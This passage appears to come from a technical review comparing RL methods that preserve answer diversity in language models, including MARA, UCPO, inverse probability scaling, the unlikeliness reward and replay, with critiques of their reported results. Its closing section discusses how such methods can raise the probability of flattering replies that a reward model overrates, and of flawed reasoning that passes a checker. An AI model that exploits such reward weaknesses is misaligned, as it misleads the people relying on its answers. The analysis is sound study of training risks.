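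GX-Chen and colleagues tried MARA on the task in which a model must answer 1 or 2. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often and still learned the required format. MARA also gave more variety than the ordinary reward at similar accuracy under both reverse and forward KL. In this test, changing the reward therefore helped more than changing the direction of the KL penalty. But MARA can balance the two answers only if training samples both, so the result is weak evidence about a skill that seldom appears.

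A second experiment used a learned reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on chat data, then tested the trained model on creative prompts. The rewards had no natural threshold for a good answer, so the team set τ at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. RLOO, the algorithm MARA modifies here, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers.

| Training | Training reward | Reward from another model | Varied phrases | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
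|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA did not score highest on semantic diversity, and its reverse-KL version scored lowest, although the trained models differ by less than the standard errors of about 0.009. RLOO also earned slightly more of the reward used in training, although GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA on their project page as improving diversity with no loss in quality. MARA's gains with reverse KL are uncertain too, because its lead over RLOO in distinct kinds of answer is 0.26 and each of the two figures has a standard error of about 0.24. With forward KL the lead is 0.74, which is harder to attribute to chance.

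MARA's result on meaning may be weak because it equalises the probabilities of individual responses, not of methods or ideas. If one method has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has ten, a target that gives every wording the same probability makes the first method a hundred times as likely. An experiment on designing drug molecules fits this explanation. On one task, MARA raised the number of different high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of structurally distinct groups went from 67 to 59, a change within the variation between runs.

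### Counting outcomes

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling as a remedy for the drift towards common answers, and applies it to GRPO. The training code groups the sampled responses by final outcome, regardless of wording, and divides each response's reward by the fraction of samples with the same outcome.

For example, suppose 12 of 16 responses reach correct outcome A, one reaches correct outcome B, and three are wrong. Each A response gets a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and the single B response gets 16. The total reward for each outcome is 16, so A no longer gains from being common. In the paper's idealised model, training can settle where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would get 53 and 47 per cent, a far smaller difference than the exponential in the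 usual target would produce at a low β.

The paper tests the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid solutions, where a program can list every one. The tasks include finding every causal graph that fits some data and every block structure that fits a view from above. In the causal task, the model trained with the method found 44 per cent of the valid solutions, compared with 16 per cent for a model trained with ordinary GRPO. The figures were 90 and 32 per cent in the block task, and 61 and 10 per cent in a task on Boolean programs.

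These are large gains, but they depend on the settings. In the causal task, groups of four samples gave only 17.6 per cent, hardly better than GRPO. With the reward for a correct outcome capped at 5, recovery was 43.9 per cent for groups of 16, 25.6 per cent for groups of 32 and 42.2 per cent for groups of 64. The paper describes a trade-off between accurate estimates and stable training, but this doesn't explain why the score falls and then rises again as the groups get larger.

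The molecule results raise a different doubt, about the baseline. This paper and GX-Chen and colleagues both use an established algorithm called REINVENT. On one shared task, REINVENT needed about 1,400 evaluations to find 100 good molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, but in this paper it couldn't find that many in 5,000. Inverse probability scaling needed 773. The two teams must have run REINVENT under different conditions, and the size of the improvement depends on which baseline is right.

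The cap limits how much the method helps rare behaviours. If A has a probability of 50 per cent and B has 0.5 per cent, A receives a hundred times as much total reward as B under ordinary rewards. In groups of 16 with a cap of 5, each A typically receives 2 and each B receives 5, so A still receives about 40 times as much in total. When an outcome is as rare as B, the method slows the drift but does not stop it.

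The result also depends on how the developer defines an outcome. In mathematics, the obvious definition is the final number, but then all correct solutions to a problem count as the same outcome, and nothing protects a rare proof method. In one of the paper's tests, the policy kept both destinations on a grid but still narrowed to a few of the routes to each. Protecting methods would require a classifier that recognises them.

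Making probabilities proportional to reward is also difficult in RLHF, because it only makes sense if rewards are non-negative and zero means worthless. Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to rewards of 0.1 and 1 would not affect the predicted preferences, but it would change the target probabilities from 9 and 91 per cent to 48 and 52 per cent.

### Shifting credit among correct answers

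Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the method that Lochab and colleagues derive from their theorem on indifference, leaves the total credit for correct answers alone and divides it differently. Its objective is

log Z − τ · KL(u ‖ q)

where Z is the total probability of a correct answer, q is the policy's distribution among correct answers, and u gives all of them equal probability. Here τ is a weight, not a threshold. The divergence averages over u, so it penalises a policy heavily for nearly dropping any correct answer.

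The training code weights each correct sample partly by the inverse of its probability. If τ = 0.5 and one of four correct samples is a tenth as likely as each of the others, that sample gets 2.04 times its usual advantage and the other three get 0.65 times theirs, so the total advantage doesn't change. Real solutions differ in probability by much larger factors. If the formula uses the probability of the whole response, almost all of the redistributed credit will go to the least likely correct sample, even if it is unlikely only because it is longer or oddly worded.

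Lochab and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems with UCPO, GRPO and five other methods meant to preserve variety. The table gives average scores on five tests.

| Starting model | GRPO, pass@1 | UCPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@64 | Best other method, pass@64 | UCPO, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
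| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 72.4 | 73.2 |

UCPO clearly beats GRPO at pass@64, but it doesn't clearly beat the best of the other methods. Its leads over that rival are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 points, and two of the five tests have only 30 problems, so solving one more problem on either would raise the average by 0.67 points. UCPO's advantage is that it loses less accuracy, with a pass@1 1.2 to 4.6 points higher than that rival's. Its correct solutions also had the least overlap in their mathematical expressions, with an average diversity score of 0.215 against 0.187 for the next best method. The runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show how UCPO would work alongside one.

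*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) avoids the problem of extreme probabilities by ranking the samples for each problem from most to least likely under the current policy. It then reduces the reward for a correct answer by up to 25 per cent. The most likely sample earns 0.75 if it is correct, the least likely earns almost 1, and wrong answers still earn nothing. The effect grows as the policy improves. When more than about 86 per cent of a group is correct, a reward of 0.75 is below the group's average, so training makes the most likely correct answer less likely.

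He et al. tested an unlikeliness reward on proofs in Lean, with 32 samples per problem. They first found that ordinary GRPO usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the least likely ones. The GRPO model beat its starting model with few attempts but did worse with many. Adding the unlikeliness reward substantially improved results at large numbers of attempts and slightly worsened them at one and two.

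The new runs in that comparison also raised the KL penalty coefficient from 0.02 to 0.10, so He et al. ran a control with only the higher coefficient. The control stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but did not substantially improve on the starting model. A stronger penalty could therefore preserve what the model already did, but making rare proofs more likely required changing the updates. The penalty was a term in the loss, so its gradient may have been closer to that of forward KL, as in other GRPO experiments.

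Taking extra update steps on each batch worked nearly as well as the unlikeliness reward. GRPO limits how far one batch can raise an answer's probability. Likely answers reach this limit first, so the extra steps mostly help the unlikely ones. In one pass through 9,600 training problems, the starting model solved 7,707 with 32 attempts each, and GRPO solved 7,860. GRPO with two update steps and the higher KL coefficient solved 8,008, while the unlikeliness reward with one step solved 8,023. Combining the two solved 8,065. He and colleagues prefer the reward because extra steps slow training down and can make it unstable.

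### Separate weights for entropy and the reference

The reverse KL equals a cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref over the policy's responses, minus the policy's entropy. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each its own weight and maximise

E_π[r] + α·H(π) − β·H(π, π_ref)

where H(π) is the entropy and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy. Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary penalty. The target is proportional to π_ref^(β/α)·exp(r/α), which is the same family as H-DPO's. Omura and colleagues mostly used it to make the policy sharper, while Slocum and colleagues raise α to make it broader. If the reference gives two equally good methods 99 and 1 per cent, setting α to twice β raises the rarer one to 9 per cent.

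Slocum and colleagues are mainly concerned about minority opinion. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer one of two answers that the reference considers equally likely. The usual target at β = 0.1 gives the minority's answer about once in a million responses, while α = 1 gives it 20 per cent of the time. But keeping β at 0.1 with α = 1 also divides the reference's log ratios by ten. A garbled answer that was 50 nats less likely than a normal one becomes only 5 nats less likely, or about 1/150 as likely as the normal one, and there are far more ways to write a garbled answer than a good one. The researchers found that intermediate values of α worked best.

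The method has a version for preference pairs that needs neither a verifier nor online sampling. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct this way and compared it with DPO sampled at higher temperatures, using nine combinations of a diversity measure and a quality measure. It gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling in all nine, and in six it also beat every other sampling method they tried. Raising α flattens the distribution over whole responses, whereas raising the temperature adds randomness at every token, which is more likely to spoil a long answer.

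The evidence on rare skills comes from hard school mathematics problems, which a similar model needed more than 64 attempts to solve. With 128 attempts, the new method did 10 per cent better on these than ordinary DPO and 4 per cent better than DPO at a higher temperature. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems. The hard problems were only part of a sample of 200, so the gain may amount to a few problems.

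### Training on old text

All of these methods change how training treats the responses it already has, while replay adds text that the current policy might never produce. Ouyang and colleagues used replay for InstructGPT in 2022, combining each RL update with ordinary next-word prediction on text from GPT-3's pre-training data. RL alone had lowered the model's scores on several standard tests, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP. Mixing in pre-training text could reverse the declines on those two tests with little reduction in reward, whereas a larger KL coefficient reduced reward more and never fully restored the scores.

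Training the policy to predict stored text minimises the forward KL from that text's distribution to the policy. A behaviour that makes up 1 per cent of the stored text supplies 1 per cent of the training examples, even after the policy has stopped producing it. Adding this prediction loss to the reverse-KL penalty therefore pulls the policy strongly back towards lost behaviours, which the penalty alone does not do.

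The skills that replay protects depend on what the developer stores. Pre-training text consists mostly of documents, so it helps maintain skills that RL prompts seldom call on, such as translation, but it is less likely to preserve an unusual method for solving a particular kind of problem. That requires storing worked answers, an approach that more recent experiments support. DPH-RL preserved the most coverage when it rehearsed correct answers to every training problem, with some loss of single-attempt accuracy, and Bansal and colleagues raised pass@32 by combining RL with fine-tuning on stored solutions.

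Finding a rare answer once also takes much less compute than relying on RL to keep finding it. If the reference model solves a problem by some method once in a thousand attempts, 3,000 attempts before training have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one example. An RL run with 16 samples per problem would sample the method on only 1.6 per cent of its visits to that problem.

### What each remedy needs

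| Remedy | What the developer needs | Must the policy still sample the skill? | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARA | A reward threshold | Yes | Equal probability for good responses |
| Inverse probability scaling | Countable outcomes, non-negative rewards | Yes | Probability in proportion to reward |
| UCPO | A check for correctness | Yes | Equal probability for correct responses |
| Unlikeliness reward | A check for correctness | Yes | The less likely correct responses in each group |
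| Separate entropy weight | Preference pairs or any reward | Not in the version for pairs | A flatter distribution over all responses |
| Replay | Old text or stored answers | No | Whatever the store contains |

The first four remedies shift credit between good answers to the same prompt, so they need at least two to compare. This limit is often hard to see in their results. If only one of 16 samples is correct, MARA makes that sample its own anchor and leaves its reward unchanged. UCPO gives it all the credit, as GRPO already does. The other two methods rescale its reward, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the change. These methods therefore do no more than ordinary GRPO on a problem that the model barely solves. They help most when the samples still include several correct answers to a prompt.

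For a skill that the policy has almost stopped producing, replaying stored examples is more dependable than changing the reward, because a reward can't reinforce an answer that training never samples. The two approaches could also be combined. Replay would keep a method common enough to appear in the samples, and the reward change would stop the usual method from displacing it.

### Good answers and overrated ones

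MARA treats every answer above its threshold as equally good, including those that a learned reward model has scored too highly. Suppose an empty but flattering reply scores as well as a helpful one but is a million times less likely under the reference model. Under the usual target, it remains a million times less likely. MARA makes the two equally likely, which removes the protection the KL penalty was meant to provide. A reward model with one such weakness will usually overrate many similar replies, and each would get as much probability as the helpful answer.

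MARA protects against extreme scores. If a bad reply scores 5 points above every other answer, the usual target at β = 0.1 multiplies its relative probability by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. MARA ignores how far a reply exceeds the threshold, so this one would get no more probability than any other reply above it. This may partly explain why the MARA models in the creative test scored slightly lower than RLOO on the reward model used in training but higher on a different one. The result is encouraging, although two reward models can share the same mistakes.

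The paper on inverse probability scaling acknowledges the same danger, noting that greater diversity can preserve undesirable behaviour if the reward doesn't penalise it enough. Splitting the KL penalty carries a milder risk because it weakens the reference's influence over both good and bad responses. Replay can preserve undesirable behaviour if the stored answers contain it, but a developer can inspect them before training begins.

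A program that checks answers reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. Lean verifies every step of a proof, so an unlikely proof that passes is still valid. A checker that compares only the final number will accept a lucky guess or two errors that cancel out. Flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer may well be less common than sound reasoning, in which case UCPO and the unlikeliness reward would give it extra credit for being rare.
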